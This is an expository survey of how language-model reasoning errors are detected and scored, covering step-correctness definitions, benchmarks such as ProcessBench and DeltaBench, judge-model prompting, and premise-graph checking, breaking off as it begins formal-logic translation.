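# Detecting and correcting errors in the reasoning steps of language models

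## Reasoning steps, errors and how detection is scored

A large language model writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece according to the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations. On problems that need several inferences, such models usually do better when they write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps are called a *chain of thought*, or reasoning chain. In an example from *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022), the question is "6/3 − 1?", the chain is "6/3 is 2. 2 − 1 is 1." and the answer is 1. Early models needed a few worked examples in the prompt to write a chain, but newer "thinking" models do it without them.

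Error detection means finding the wrong steps in a model's reasoning chain, and error correction means repairing them. Wrong steps mislead anyone who reads the chain to learn how the model reached its answer, and an early error can make every later step wrong. Checking only the final answer is a poor substitute for checking the steps, because a model can reach the right answer through wrong steps, and a chain that ends in a wrong answer may still consist mostly of sound ones.

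### Notation, and where a step ends

In *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025) use a notation that suits most methods in this field. The question is x, the chain z consists of N steps, z1 to zN, and the final answer is y. The reference answer, which counts as correct, is y*. Each step zi has a label vi, which is 1 if the step is true and 0 if it is false. Kim and colleagues call this label the step's "veracity" and treat it as a hidden variable that a method has to infer. A chain of N steps has 2^N possible sets of labels, so a chain of seven steps has 128.

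A *prefix* is the question and the steps up to a given point. An *outcome label* records only whether y matches y*. *Localization* means identifying which step is wrong, which is harder than detecting that the chain contains a wrong step.

All this requires the text to be cut into steps, and researchers have no agreed way of doing so. *TRACES* (2026), a study of how to stop long chains early, lists four approaches: cutting by token or sentence, cutting by paragraph, placing boundaries at special tokens or where the model's uncertainty changes, and asking a language model to do the cutting. Most published work puts a boundary at every blank line, according to *Reasoning Jury* (2026). That rule fails when a model uses single line breaks or few breaks of any kind. When a language model does the cutting, the boundaries can move from one run to the next, and the model may alter the text.

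Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, had a 72-billion-parameter model re-divide thousands of mathematics solutions into steps. They found changed content in fewer than 0.5% of the solutions and dropped any whose final answer had changed. *AbductionBench* (2026) divides reasoning more conservatively, prompting a model to keep a chain's own numbering where there is one and otherwise to allow one inference per step.

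How the reasoning is divided into steps affects every number calculated afterwards. If a paragraph has one false sentence and four true ones, dividing by paragraph gives one wrong step out of one, while dividing by sentence gives one out of five.

### Four meanings of a correct step

People who call a step "correct" may mean any of four things. The step may be *true in itself*, meaning that it agrees with the facts of the problem regardless of the earlier steps. It may be *valid*, meaning that it follows from the question and the earlier steps, assuming those steps are right. It may belong to an *error-free prefix*, meaning that it and every step before it are right. Or it may be *useful* for reaching the answer.

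A problem from GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues released in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), shows how the four differ. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, so she sells 9 eggs and earns $18. If a solution starts with 17 eggs instead and carries that mistake through the later steps, it concludes that she sells 10 eggs and earns $20.

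| Step | True in itself | Valid | In an error-free prefix | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The ducks lay 17 eggs. | no | no | no | no |
| 2. After breakfast, 14 eggs are left. | no | yes | no | no |
| 3. After baking, 10 eggs are left. | no | yes | no | no |
| 4. Each egg sells for $2. | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 5. Janet earns $20. | no | yes | no | no |

Only step 1 contains a new mistake. Under the definitions in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025), it is a native error. Steps 2, 3 and 5 are accumulation errors, because each is valid but has at least one wrong premise. Step 4 is not an accumulation error, because it relies only on the question.

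Suppose next that step 3 had put the number of eggs left at 9. The step is invalid, because 14 minus 4 is not 9. But 9 is the true number, so a model that continues from it will multiply by two and arrive at $18. The two mistakes cancel, and the invalid step is both true and useful. Conversely, a step can be valid and true without being useful. "Janet eats 21 eggs a week" follows from the question and could appear in a correct chain, but it doesn't help the model reach the answer.

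The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of usefulness. Progress is whether a step belongs to a correct solution, and value is the probability of reaching the right answer from that point on. Step 4 in the table is useful only as progress, because a model that uses its own count of 10 eggs after this step still reaches the wrong answer of $20.

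The value reading is popular because it needs no human labels. One samples several continuations (*rollouts*) from a prefix to a final answer and counts how many are correct. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, object that such counts estimate utility but don't measure intrinsic correctness. Their data come from planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks into a target arrangement, where a program can grade each move exactly. An impossible move scores 0. A legal move scores 0.25 if it makes the goal unreachable, 0.5 if it has to be undone, 0.75 if it is roundabout and 1 if it is optimal. Saparov and He similarly distinguish valid steps from useful ones in logic. If the goal is to prove that Fae the cat is not herbivorous, "Fae is a mammal" may follow from the premises and still be what they call misleading.

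Sometimes only a dataset's examples show which meaning it uses. Kim and colleagues corrupt the duck-egg problem differently from the table above. They start from a correct seven-step chain with the outputs 16, 13, 9, 9, 2, 18, 18 and change some numbers independently to get 17, 12, 10, 9, 1, 18, 18. Their labels are false, false, false, true, false, true, true. Step 6 multiplies the eggs by the price and outputs 18. It is labelled true even though step 5 put the price at $1, so the labels record whether each step is true in itself. A judge who looked for validity would reject step 6, and also step 4, where 10 eggs become 9 for no reason. The same checker could therefore score worse under one reading than the other. One remedy is to score the readings separately, as the grading prompt in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) does with independent correctness, prefix correctness and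 usefulness.

### Why many datasets mark only the first error

Zheng and colleagues avoid much of this trouble by asking only for the position of the earliest wrong step, or a verdict that there is none. They do this because labels after the first error become debatable. If a step computes x = 2 when the correct value is 3, later steps may apply the rules of algebra correctly to the wrong value, and it is hard to say whether those steps are right.

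Up to the first error, the readings nearly coincide. If all earlier steps are true, anything that follows from them is also true, so a false step must be invalid. The exception is a lucky guess, which is true but unsupported. Zheng and colleagues count missing justification as an error if it affects the solution, along with wrong calculations, invalid deductions and misapplied concepts. Marking only the first error also reduces the possible answers for a seven-step chain from 128 sets of labels to eight, which are the seven steps and "no error". Human experts still often disagree about which step is the first error.

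Marking only the first error leaves every later step unlabelled. In the duck-egg table, an annotator would mark step 1 and stop, and a checker would get no credit for recognizing that step 4 is sound. Mukherjee and colleagues criticize earlier work for this, and they use the category of accumulation errors to try to label the later steps. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, uses a different rule. It marks a later step incorrect if the step uses the earlier mistake as a premise to advance the argument, and it gives that step the same error type as the original mistake. A later step that only restates the current position stays correct. This rule would mark steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 of the duck-egg chain wrong.

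### The test material

Four datasets supply much of the evidence on error detection. They differ in where the errors come from, which matters more than their subject.

PrOntoQA, the dataset of Saparov and He, consists of logic problems generated by a program. The program first creates a hierarchy of three to ten categories, then builds a proof by moving up the hierarchy one rule at a time. For example, from "all cats are carnivores" and "Fae is a cat", it concludes "Fae is a carnivore". A simple grammar turns the result into English. The categories can be invented, as in "every yumpus is an impus", so that a model cannot rely on facts it memorized in training, and extra distractor sentences block shortcuts to the answer. The experimenter sets the length of the proof in *hops*, where one hop is one application of a rule. Each hop takes more than one written sentence, and a five-hop proof can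 run to 13 steps.

GSM8K contains 8,500 word problems like the one about the ducks. *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) presents a dataset of the same name, with 12,247 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Crowd workers received groups of concepts that share the same relation to a source concept and wrote questions that distinguish between them. One question is about where to find wild cats, with the options trouble, a dog's mouth, nature, the floor and a warm place.

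Kim and colleagues turn these three sets into tests of error detection by adding errors to reasoning chains. For PrOntoQA, the generator supplies a correct chain, and they negate each statement with probability one half. For CommonsenseQA, they give a stronger model, GPT-4.1, the right answer and have it write a chain, which they assume is correct, then negate statements in the same way. For GSM8K, they also use chains from GPT-4.1, then shift numbers by one, double them or halve them until half the steps are wrong (four of seven in the duck-egg example). This method labels every step with almost no effort, but the errors are unnatural. They are far more frequent than in most real chains that reach the right answer, and they do not propagate. For example, the corrupted duck-egg chain starts at 17 eggs and still ends at $18.

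ProcessBench contains errors that models made on their own. Zheng and colleagues collected solutions from twelve open models to problems from four mathematics sets: GSM8K, the competition problems of MATH, and the olympiad-level OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Of the 3,400 cases, 400 come from GSM8K and 1,000 from each of the other sets. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics, who had the reference solutions, marked the first error in each solution. Half the solutions in every set reach the right final answer. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same design to 3,595 cases in science and logic.

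### How often steps are wrong

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often right answers and right steps go together. It used 1,000 random solutions to mathematics problems, generated by Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, without its extended "thinking" mode. In the 388 solutions with a right answer, 350 of 1,928 steps (18.2%) were wrong, and 194 of these solutions contained at least one wrong step. In solutions with a wrong answer, 1,622 of 3,252 steps (49.9%) were right.

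The judge was another language model, which the paper does not name. It was given the question, the reference answer and the steps so far, and its prompt told it to assume that the earlier steps were correct. The figures therefore measure validity. In the duck-egg table, this judge should pass steps 2 to 5, four of the five steps in a solution with a wrong answer, and such steps presumably make up much of the 49.9%. The judge also appears to have made mistakes. It marked no step wrong in 18 of the 609 wrong-answer solutions, which should be impossible if the final answer follows from steps that are all valid. Xie and colleagues found 89.3% agreement between a judge and human annotators, but that judge was checking solutions against a list of criteria, so the figure does not apply here.

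The human labels in ProcessBench give a second estimate, by solution instead of by step. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained an error on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The solutions came from models dating from 2024 or earlier, and stronger models will make fewer errors on the same problems. The increase in errors with difficulty is probably more durable than the percentages, since it held for all the models in the sample.

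### Scores for step labels

*Hamming similarity* is the share of steps in a chain whose label a method predicts correctly, averaged over chains. If a method gets all seven labels in Kim and colleagues' duck-egg chain right except the one for the price, its similarity on that chain is 6/7, or about 0.86.

*Exact match*, a stricter measure, is the share of chains in which every label is right. The same prediction scores 0. Exact match falls quickly as chains get longer. If a method labels each step correctly with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it gets every label right in 86% of three-step chains and 51% of 13-step chains.

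Neither number means much without the score for guessing. Let q be the share of wrong steps, and let a guesser mark steps "true" with probability r without looking at them. It is right about a true step with probability r and about a false one with probability 1 − r, so its expected Hamming similarity is

r(1 − q) + (1 − r)q.

When half the steps are corrupted, q is 1/2 and the expression equals 1/2 for every r, so a guesser scores 0.5 whether it flips coins or marks every step true. This is the baseline for guessing in Kim and colleagues' tests. Among Xie and colleagues' solutions with right answers, q is 0.182, and marking every step true scores about 0.82. A similarity of 0.8, which is a good result on half-corrupted chains, is therefore no better on these solutions than marking every step true.

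*Balanced accuracy* corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on right steps and the accuracy on wrong steps. In the sample of Xie and colleagues, a checker that marked every step right when the final answer is right, and every step wrong when it is wrong, would agree with the judge on 3,208 of 5,180 steps, or 61.9%. Marking every step right regardless of the answer would agree on 3,200, or 61.8%. The two methods are almost tied on plain accuracy, but balanced accuracy shows that the final answer does carry some information about the steps. The first method is correct on 49.3% of the right steps and 82.3% of the wrong ones, for a score of 65.8%, while marking everything right is correct on 100% and 0%, for a score of 50%.

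The *ProcessBench F1* applies to first-error datasets. It is the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), of the accuracy a on faulty chains, where the checker must name exactly the first wrong step, and the accuracy b on clean chains, where it must report no error. With 60% on faulty chains and 90% on clean ones, the F1 is 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / 1.5, or 72%, compared with an ordinary average of 75%. The gap widens as the two accuracies move apart. A checker that never reports an error scores 0% on faulty chains and 100% on clean ones, which gives an ordinary average of 50% but an F1 of 0. The usual F1 in machine learning combines precision and recall instead.

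A checker gets no credit on a faulty chain if it places the error even one step off, so its score depends on how the chain was divided into steps. The score also depends on a threshold if the checker gives graded scores, as many process reward models (models trained to score each step) do. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) places the error at the first step where the estimated probability that the steps so far are valid drops below 0.5. Sun and colleagues tune the threshold for each subject on about 40 labelled chains, which they leave out of the test. The checkers that need a threshold therefore get a little labelled data from the test domain.

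## Asking a language model to judge each step

The most direct way to find wrong steps is to show the chain to a language model and ask it where the errors are. A model prompted this way is a *judge model*, which some papers call a critic. It needs no extra training and can explain its verdict. Its performance depends on the prompt format, whether it reasons before answering, and the kind of chain it reads.

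### Prompt formats and their costs

In the format that takes the least compute, the judge reads the question and the whole chain once and judges all the steps in one response. For the duck-egg solution that starts with 17 eggs, it would return either five labels or only the number of the first wrong step. Zheng and colleagues use the second option for ProcessBench, where −1 means the chain has no errors.

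The judge can also label one step per call. Each prompt then contains the question, the steps so far and the labels already assigned, so the judge can use v1 to vi−1 when choosing vi. A chain of N steps takes N calls, and each call rereads the earlier steps, so the judge reads N(N + 1)/2 steps in total instead of N. For 16 steps, that is 136 instead of 16. A system that stores its computation for the shared prefix avoids most of the extra work.

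When a judge labels steps one at a time, an early mistake can spread. If the judge wrongly accepts "The ducks lay 17 eggs" and then treats it as true, it will also accept the next steps, which follow from it, and report no errors. Asking for all the labels in one response doesn't fully remove this problem, because a language model generates the labels in order and each can influence the next.

*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares one-pass judging with Graph of Verification (GoV), a method that groups steps into blocks and checks each block against the question and the blocks accepted so far. On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, the open model Qwen2.5-32B located the first error in 46% of faulty chains in one pass and in 68% with GoV, while its accuracy on error-free chains fell from 98% to 95%. DeepSeek-V3.2 located the first error in about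 80% of faulty chains with either method, but GoV raised its accuracy on error-free chains from 79% to 95%. Llama-3.3-70B's results hardly changed. The one-pass figures come from the benchmark's leaderboard, so differences in set-up may account for part of these gaps.

A third choice is whether the judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict. One ProcessBench solution relies on the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ). The reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview tested the identity at 30°, found that the two sides had opposite signs, and correctly identified the step with the error. Sun and colleagues measured the benefit by switching the "thinking" mode of several models on and off. Thinking raised the ProcessBench F1 of the small model Qwen3-4B from 54.1 to 73.6, but raised that of Gemini-3.8-flash only from 83.4 to 84.4. Thinking also requires much more output. They allowed up to 32,768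 tokens (word pieces) per verdict, while giving only the step's index takes a few.

A judge that reasons at length may also solve the problem itself and compare answers instead of checking the steps. It can then detect that the final answer is wrong without finding the step that caused the error, and if its own solution is wrong, it may reject a correct one. The human experts who labelled ProcessBench had a similar difficulty. They hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions.

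A judge can find the step that contains an error without understanding the error. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a judge that picked the right step in a graph-theory problem about handshakes but gave 22 as the corrected answer, when the true answer was 12. The paper therefore gives credit only if the judge also supplies a correction that leads to a valid solution. The usual ProcessBench score has no such requirement.

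The wording and contents of the prompt matter too. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) found that adding a reference solution lowered one 32-billion-parameter model's overall accuracy on Omni-MATH from 69% to 58%, but lowered the stronger gpt-oss-120b's accuracy by only about one point.

Majority voting runs the same prompt several times and takes the most common verdict, which multiplies the compute by the number of samples. It removes occasional mistakes but reinforces consistent ones. If a judge names the right step in 80% of its samples and one particular wrong step in the rest, a vote over three independent samples is right about 90% of the time. If the judge is right in only 40% of its samples and names the same wrong step in the rest, voting lowers its success rate to about 35%.

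### Scores on ProcessBench

When Zheng and colleagues published ProcessBench in December 2024, most small open models were poor judges. Even with a vote over eight samples, Llama-3.1-8B averaged an F1 of 5.1 across the four subsets and Qwen2.5-7B averaged 32.6. Larger models did better, with Qwen2.5-72B reaching 61.2, close to the 61.9 of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Models trained to reason scored higher still. QwQ-32B-Preview reached 71.5, and OpenAI's o1-mini reached 87.9 from a single sample.

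By 2025, open reasoning models performed nearly as well as o1-mini. Wu and colleagues tested several, again with a vote over eight samples. They report accuracy over all chains and over clean chains, and the accuracy on faulty chains can be calculated from these figures and the number of chains of each kind. The table shows results for the easiest and hardest subsets when the models had no reference solution, along with the ProcessBench F1 averaged over all four subsets.

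| Judge | GSM8K, faulty | GSM8K, clean | Omni-MATH, faulty | Omni-MATH, clean | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 87% | 98% | 76% | 83% | 86.4 |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 86% | 98% | 78% | 81% | 86.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 86% | 97% | 73% | 88% | 85.8 |
| OPV-32B | 83% | 97% | 69% | 83% | 83.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 71% | 98% | 53% | 88% | 75.2 |

Wu and colleagues trained one of the judges, OPV-32B, themselves. DeepSeek-V3-0324 is the only one of the five judges that doesn't reason at length before answering. It recognizes error-free chains as well as DeepSeek-R1 does, but locates far fewer errors.

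These judges are much better at noticing an error than at locating it. On Omni-MATH, gpt-oss-120b reported an error in 99% of the faulty chains, but it came within one step of the human-labeled step in 87% and named the exact step in 76%. *C2-Faith* (2026) studies the same gap by inserting single errors at known positions. It cites BIG-Bench Mistake, an earlier dataset on which models also struggled to locate errors.

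Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the human labels. The first three annotators agreed on only 48% of the faulty Omni-MATH chains that Zheng and colleagues kept, and the rest needed a fourth or fifth opinion. Zheng and colleagues left out about 30% of all solutions because the annotators never agreed on them. gpt-oss-120b reports an error in 17% of the Omni-MATH chains labeled error-free. It may be too strict in these cases, or the experts may have missed something.

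The 2026 results also suggest that ProcessBench no longer separates strong judges well. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.5 scored 80.1 with thinking and Gemini-3.8-flash scored 84.4, both below o1-mini's 87.9 in 2024. Prompts and sampling differed, so the lower scores don't mean that judges have got worse. Small models have improved, and Qwen3-4B with thinking (73.6) slightly outscores GPT-5.5 without it (72.7).

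### Long chains that correct themselves

The solutions in ProcessBench come from models that write an answer straight through, usually in five to nine steps. Thinking models write much longer chains, in which they try an approach, abandon it, and go back to check earlier work. The first error matters less in such a chain because the model may correct it later. For example, a model might write that the ducks lay 17 eggs, notice that the question says 16, and then solve the problem correctly. A judge looking for the first error would still reject the chain.

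He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, built DeltaBench to test how well models judge long chains of reasoning. It has 1,236 chains from three early thinking models, averaging 4,418 tokens each and covering mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The researchers split each chain at blank lines, then had GPT-4 group the pieces into sections that each deal with one subtask, about 16 per chain. Human annotators recorded whether each section contained an error, whether it helped to reach the answer, and whether it contained reflection on earlier work.

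On average, 27% of the sections were redundant, and about 68% of the reflections did not lead to the right answer. These rates may not hold for thinking models in general, since He and colleagues selected chains that were likely to contain errors. Still, they show that a judge can't assume a passage beginning "wait, let me check" has corrected an error.

The judge has to list every faulty section, not only the first. Its score is a standard F1, which combines the share of faulty sections it finds with the share of its reports that are right, averaged over chains. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, scored 40.8. It found 57% of the faulty sections, but only 37% of the sections it reported were faulty. The reasoning model o1-mini, which had led ProcessBench by a wide margin, scored 19.9, while GPT-4o-mini, a small non-reasoning model, scored 37.8. The two benchmarks use different scales, but the reversed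 ranking means that how well a model judges short solutions doesn't reliably predict how well it judges long ones. All these judges date from 2024 or early 2025, so current models may do much better.

The judges did best on chains of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens and markedly worse on chains of about 4,000 or more. They also recognized calculation errors more reliably than strategy errors. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had F1 scores of 36% and 23% respectively. All three thinking models that He and colleagues tested on their own chains judged them less well than other models' chains, with a drop of 36% for DeepSeek-R1.

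### Checking a summary instead

Wu and colleagues' *Outcome-based Process Verifier* (OPV) checks a summary of the long chain instead of the chain itself. A separate model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrites the chain as a short solution, keeping the steps that contribute to the answer and leaving out dead ends, repeated calculations and abandoned assumptions. OPV then checks the summary step by step and returns the index of the first error with an explanation. It is prompted to accept a step if a later one properly corrects it. A solution that tries several approaches can pass if one approach is sound and the conclusion is right.

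Wu and colleagues trained OPV in rounds, starting from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. In each round, the current version of OPV checked every unlabelled solution several times. They measured its confidence as the share of checks that gave the most common verdict. Experts then labelled a batch in which 80% of the solutions were those with the least agreement. The other 20% came from solutions on which OPV was consistent, so that the experts could catch its confident mistakes.

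Three experts examined each solution, ignoring flaws that two or three sentences could repair. A label was kept if all three found the solution correct, or if at least two placed the error within two steps of each other. Wu and colleagues then trained the judge on sampled verdicts that matched the labels, and afterwards used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. The reward was −1 if the judge called a faulty solution correct or a correct one faulty. Otherwise it was λ^d, where d is the distance between the named step and the labelled step and λ is between 0 and 1, so an exact match earned 1 and the reward shrank as the distance grew.

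The process produced over 40,000 labelled solutions, of which 2,202 form a test set called OPV-Bench. Without a reference solution, OPV judged 71.9% of them correctly. For a faulty solution, a correct judgment had to name the exact step containing the error. The model OPV started from scored 61.7%, Qwen3-Max-Preview 61.0% and gpt-oss-120b 57.9%. On ProcessBench, gpt-oss-120b scored higher than OPV, 84.7% to 80.9%. OPV probably benefits on OPV-Bench because its training data came from the same summarizer and followed the same labelling rules. The paper's headline F1 scores, 83.1 for OPV and 76.3 for Qwen3-Max-Preview, come from an easier test in which the judge only has to say whether a solution contains an error. They are also calculated from precision and recall on error-free solutions, so they aren't comparable with ProcessBench F1 scores.

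Wu and colleagues also ran OPV on 674,000 mathematics solutions from a public training set that had been filtered only by final answer. They checked each solution eight times and flagged the 53,700 in which at least six runs found an error. Experts examined 50 of the flagged solutions and upheld 44 of the flags. This suggests that about 7% of all the solutions reach an accepted answer through faulty reasoning, although a sample of 50 leaves a fair amount of uncertainty.

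Two of the six false alarms came from summaries that had introduced gaps into sound solutions. Wu and colleagues had used the summaries that came with the data for this run to save money. A better summarizer would reduce such mistakes, but OPV would still not receive the original chain. It can't detect an error in a passage that the summary omits, and a summarizer could fill a gap that the original left open. OPV therefore tests whether the summary's argument supports the answer. The location it gives refers to a step of the summary, so labeling the original steps requires another method.

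### Where an error starts and where it shows

Wang and colleagues address a different cause of wrong locations by distinguishing the step that introduces an error from the step where it becomes visible. In one of their examples, a medical chain explains why a ten-year-old boy has developed diabetes. Step 2 makes an unsupported causal claim. Steps 3 and 4 give plausible facts about genes and immune cells. Step 5 refers to "furosemide-producing beta cells", an obvious mistake, since furosemide is a drug and beta cells produce insulin. GoV marks step 5 as the first error, but the labelled first error is step 2.

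Their method, *Progression-aware Reasoning Origin* (PRO), needs no training and works as follows:

1. A judge checks whether each block follows from the question and the blocks before it. A second check asks whether the block is a valid basis for the next one.
2. If a block passes the first check and fails the second, the judge splits it and its successor into smaller steps and looks again. The first block with a problem that persists becomes the provisional location.
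3. The model proposes up to five candidate origins from the whole chain, including the provisional location.
4. It rewrites each candidate and tests whether the repair removes the inconsistency. It then compares the candidates and picks the most likely origin.

Judging each step this way takes many calls to the model. If an error in a seven-step chain shows only at the end, it can take 13 checks before the search for the error's origin begins.

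Wang and colleagues prove that the second check can make the first alarm come earlier but never later. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the check adds possible alarms and removes none. The proof doesn't establish that the earlier alarm is right. An ideal judge would have little need for the second check, because the first false step in a chain is also invalid, and checking each step against what precedes it would catch that step. Real judges can miss it because they accept claims that sound plausible but lack support.

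On that view, PRO should help most where unsupported claims are hard to spot, and the results fit. On the 400 GSM8K chains, its F1 differed from GoV's by −0.2 to +1.1 points across four underlying models. With DeepSeek-V3.2, PRO located two more of the 207 errors than GoV did. On MedReason, a set of 450 medical chains, half of them with an inserted error, PRO gained 2.3 to 19.5 points. Part of this gain came with lower accuracy on clean chains. With Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy rose from 28% to 40% on faulty chains but fell from 82% to 71% on clean ones. Even with PRO, no model located more than 42% of the medical errors.

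Wang and colleagues used an arithmetic task called Number Triangle Summation to vary the depth of the reasoning. With Llama-3.3-70B, PRO scored slightly below GoV on the smallest problems (98.4 against 99.4) and well above it on the largest (56.5 against 46.6). This supports the idea that tracing errors back is more useful when the errors can spread further.

In the paper's test of the components, the final comparison appears to matter most. With Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K, the full method had an F1 of 79.1. Removing only the comparison of candidates reduced it to 57.8, while removing all three main components reduced it to 68.6. The second check and the closer inspection therefore made the results worse unless the model could reconsider the whole chain afterwards.

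### Does skill in mathematics carry over?

Most judge scores come from mathematics, where a judge can often recalculate a step. LSR-Ben, a benchmark by Sun and colleagues, covers nine fields (four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning), with about 400 chains for each. Every judge they tested did worse on it than on ProcessBench. The table shows F1 scores for five of the judges with thinking off and on, and the LSR-Ben scores are averages over the nine fields.

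| Judge | ProcessBench, off | ProcessBench, on | LSR-Ben, off | LSR-Ben, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 83.4 | 84.4 | 63.8 | 64.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 | 80.1 | 50.1 | 58.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 | 55.4 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9 | 76.5 | 36.7 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.1 | 73.6 | 29.3 | 32.5 |

Small models' scores drop the most from mathematics to LSR-Ben. With thinking turned on, Qwen3-4B is 11 points behind Gemini-3.8-flash in mathematics and 32 points behind on LSR-Ben. Thinking lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 19.0 to 5.8 on abductive problems, which ask for the root cause of an observation.

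The models fail mostly on faulty chains. With thinking turned off, Gemini-3.8-flash was right on 93% of clean biology chains but located the error in only 46% of faulty ones. For Llama-3.3-70B the figures were 97% and 16%, so it approved nearly everything. GPT-5.5 more often flagged an error too early. Across all fields, it named a step before the labelled error in 42% of faulty chains and passed over the error in 18%. Gemini-3.8-flash made each mistake in 24% of them.

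The change of subject may not explain the whole drop. LSR-Ben chains average 13.7 steps, about twice as many as those in ProcessBench, and many come from newer models, whose errors may be subtler. Gemini-3.8-flash scored lowest, at 48.3, on deductive logic, which has the longest chains, at 21.1 steps. Factors other than length also matter, since the same model scored 55.3 in chemistry and 71.3 on abductive problems, where the chains are almost equally long. To separate the effects of subject and length, researchers would need mathematics and non-mathematics chains of the same length, written by the same models.

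## Checking a step against its premises and with formal tools

Long chains may be hard to judge partly because most of the text is irrelevant to the step being judged. In the duck-egg solution, "Janet earns $20" relies on only two statements, that she has 10 eggs to sell and that each egg sells for $2. These are the step's *premises*. A judge given only the premises and the step has less to read and only has to decide whether the step follows from them.

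### Numbered premises

Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried this with GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model. They first had the model check whole chains in one pass, using 50 sound and 50 flawed chains from each of six datasets. Even with two worked examples in the prompt, the model approved nearly every chain, correctly identifying 97% of the sound ones but only 7% of the flawed ones.

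In an alternative format called Natural Program, the model lists the facts in the question as #1, #2 and so on, then writes each reasoning step with the numbers of the statements it uses. For example, a step in a problem about duck eggs might read "#6 (by #1, #2): 16 − 3 = 13 eggs are left after breakfast." To check the step, a program copies it and the cited statements into a fresh prompt with one worked example, and the model answers yes or no.

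On GSM8K, this method recognized 84% of the sound reasoning and 84% of the flawed reasoning. When the model checked each step with all the earlier statements in view, the figures were 64% and 56%, so removing irrelevant text helped considerably. Without the worked example, average accuracy over the six datasets was 53%, barely above guessing. The method failed on a task that asks the model to join the last letters of several words, where it caught 6% of the errors. Each step in that task depends on all the previous ones, so there is no irrelevant text to remove.

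A step can also fail this check because it cites its premises incorrectly. In one problem, 0.81 inches of rain fell in March and 0.35 inches less in April. The model correctly calculated 0.46 inches but cited only the second fact, and the checker rejected the step. Discarding chains that failed the check slightly lowered the accuracy of the final answers, largely because some of the discarded chains had correct answers, according to Ling and colleagues.

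### Premise graphs and inherited errors

Natural Program works only if the model writes its reasoning in the required format. Mukherjee and colleagues start from an ordinary chain and have a model identify the premises of each step afterwards. The premises must be enough to verify the step, and removing any of them must make it unverifiable. Linking each step to its premises turns the chain into a graph, which they call a Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chain. Checking it takes three passes:

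1. A judge looks at each step alone for mathematical errors.
2. The judge looks at the step together with its premises for logical inconsistencies.
3. A program follows the links. If a step passed both checks but has a wrong premise, the program marks it as an accumulation error, meaning that it inherited the mistake.

A program can do the third pass without any further judgment from a model. In the duck-egg chain, once the judge has rejected the first step, the program can mark the three steps that build on its mistake.

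Models are fairly good at finding a step's premises. GPT-4o found 94% of them on GSM8K and 90% on MATH, although 14% and 31% of the statements it named were unnecessary. An extra premise does little harm, but a missing one can make a sound step look unsupported. Asking about every pair of steps separately took more computation and generally worked less well, because the models also marked statements that a step relied on only indirectly.

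Mukherjee and colleagues report that checking steps against their premises raised the accuracy of error identification by 6 to 16 percentage points. GPT-4o, for example, went from 68.5% to 79.8% on GSM8K. But the small model Llama-3.1-8B fell from 60.2% to 54.9% on MATH. The reference labels came from another model, o1-preview, and a manual inspection of 71 samples found problems with five of its error labels.

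The results by type of step show where the gain comes from. These are for GSM8K chains with a wrong final answer.

| Type of step | Llama-3.1-70B, full chain | Llama-3.1-70B, premises | GPT-4o, full chain | GPT-4o, premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 97% | 89% | 96% | 94% |
| Native error | 61% | 75% | 48% | 55% |
| Accumulation error | 12% | 58% | 13% | 45% |

The largest improvement is on inherited errors, but part of it comes from how the test defines an error. A judge that reads the full chain and calls "14 − 4 = 10 eggs are left" correct is right about the step's validity, even though the test counts this verdict as a mistake. The smaller gain on native errors is better evidence that hiding irrelevant text helps a judge. However, judges also raise more false alarms when text is hidden, especially small models. On GSM8K chains with correct answers, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell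 from 92% to 65%.

Artificial errors were easier to find than natural ones. When given the premises, GPT-4o labelled 87% of steps correctly in GSM8K chains where a model had inserted an error, compared with 65% in chains where the error occurred naturally. Tests that rely on inserted errors may therefore overstate how well a checker works.

### From a sentence to a formula

In both methods, a language model still decides whether the step follows from its premises. A formal tool can calculate this instead, once a person or program has translated the step and its premises into formal logic.

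Take a PrOntoQA problem with the premises "all cats are carnivores" and "Fae is a cat". In first-order logic, they become

∀x (Cat(x) → Carnivore(x)) and Cat(fae).

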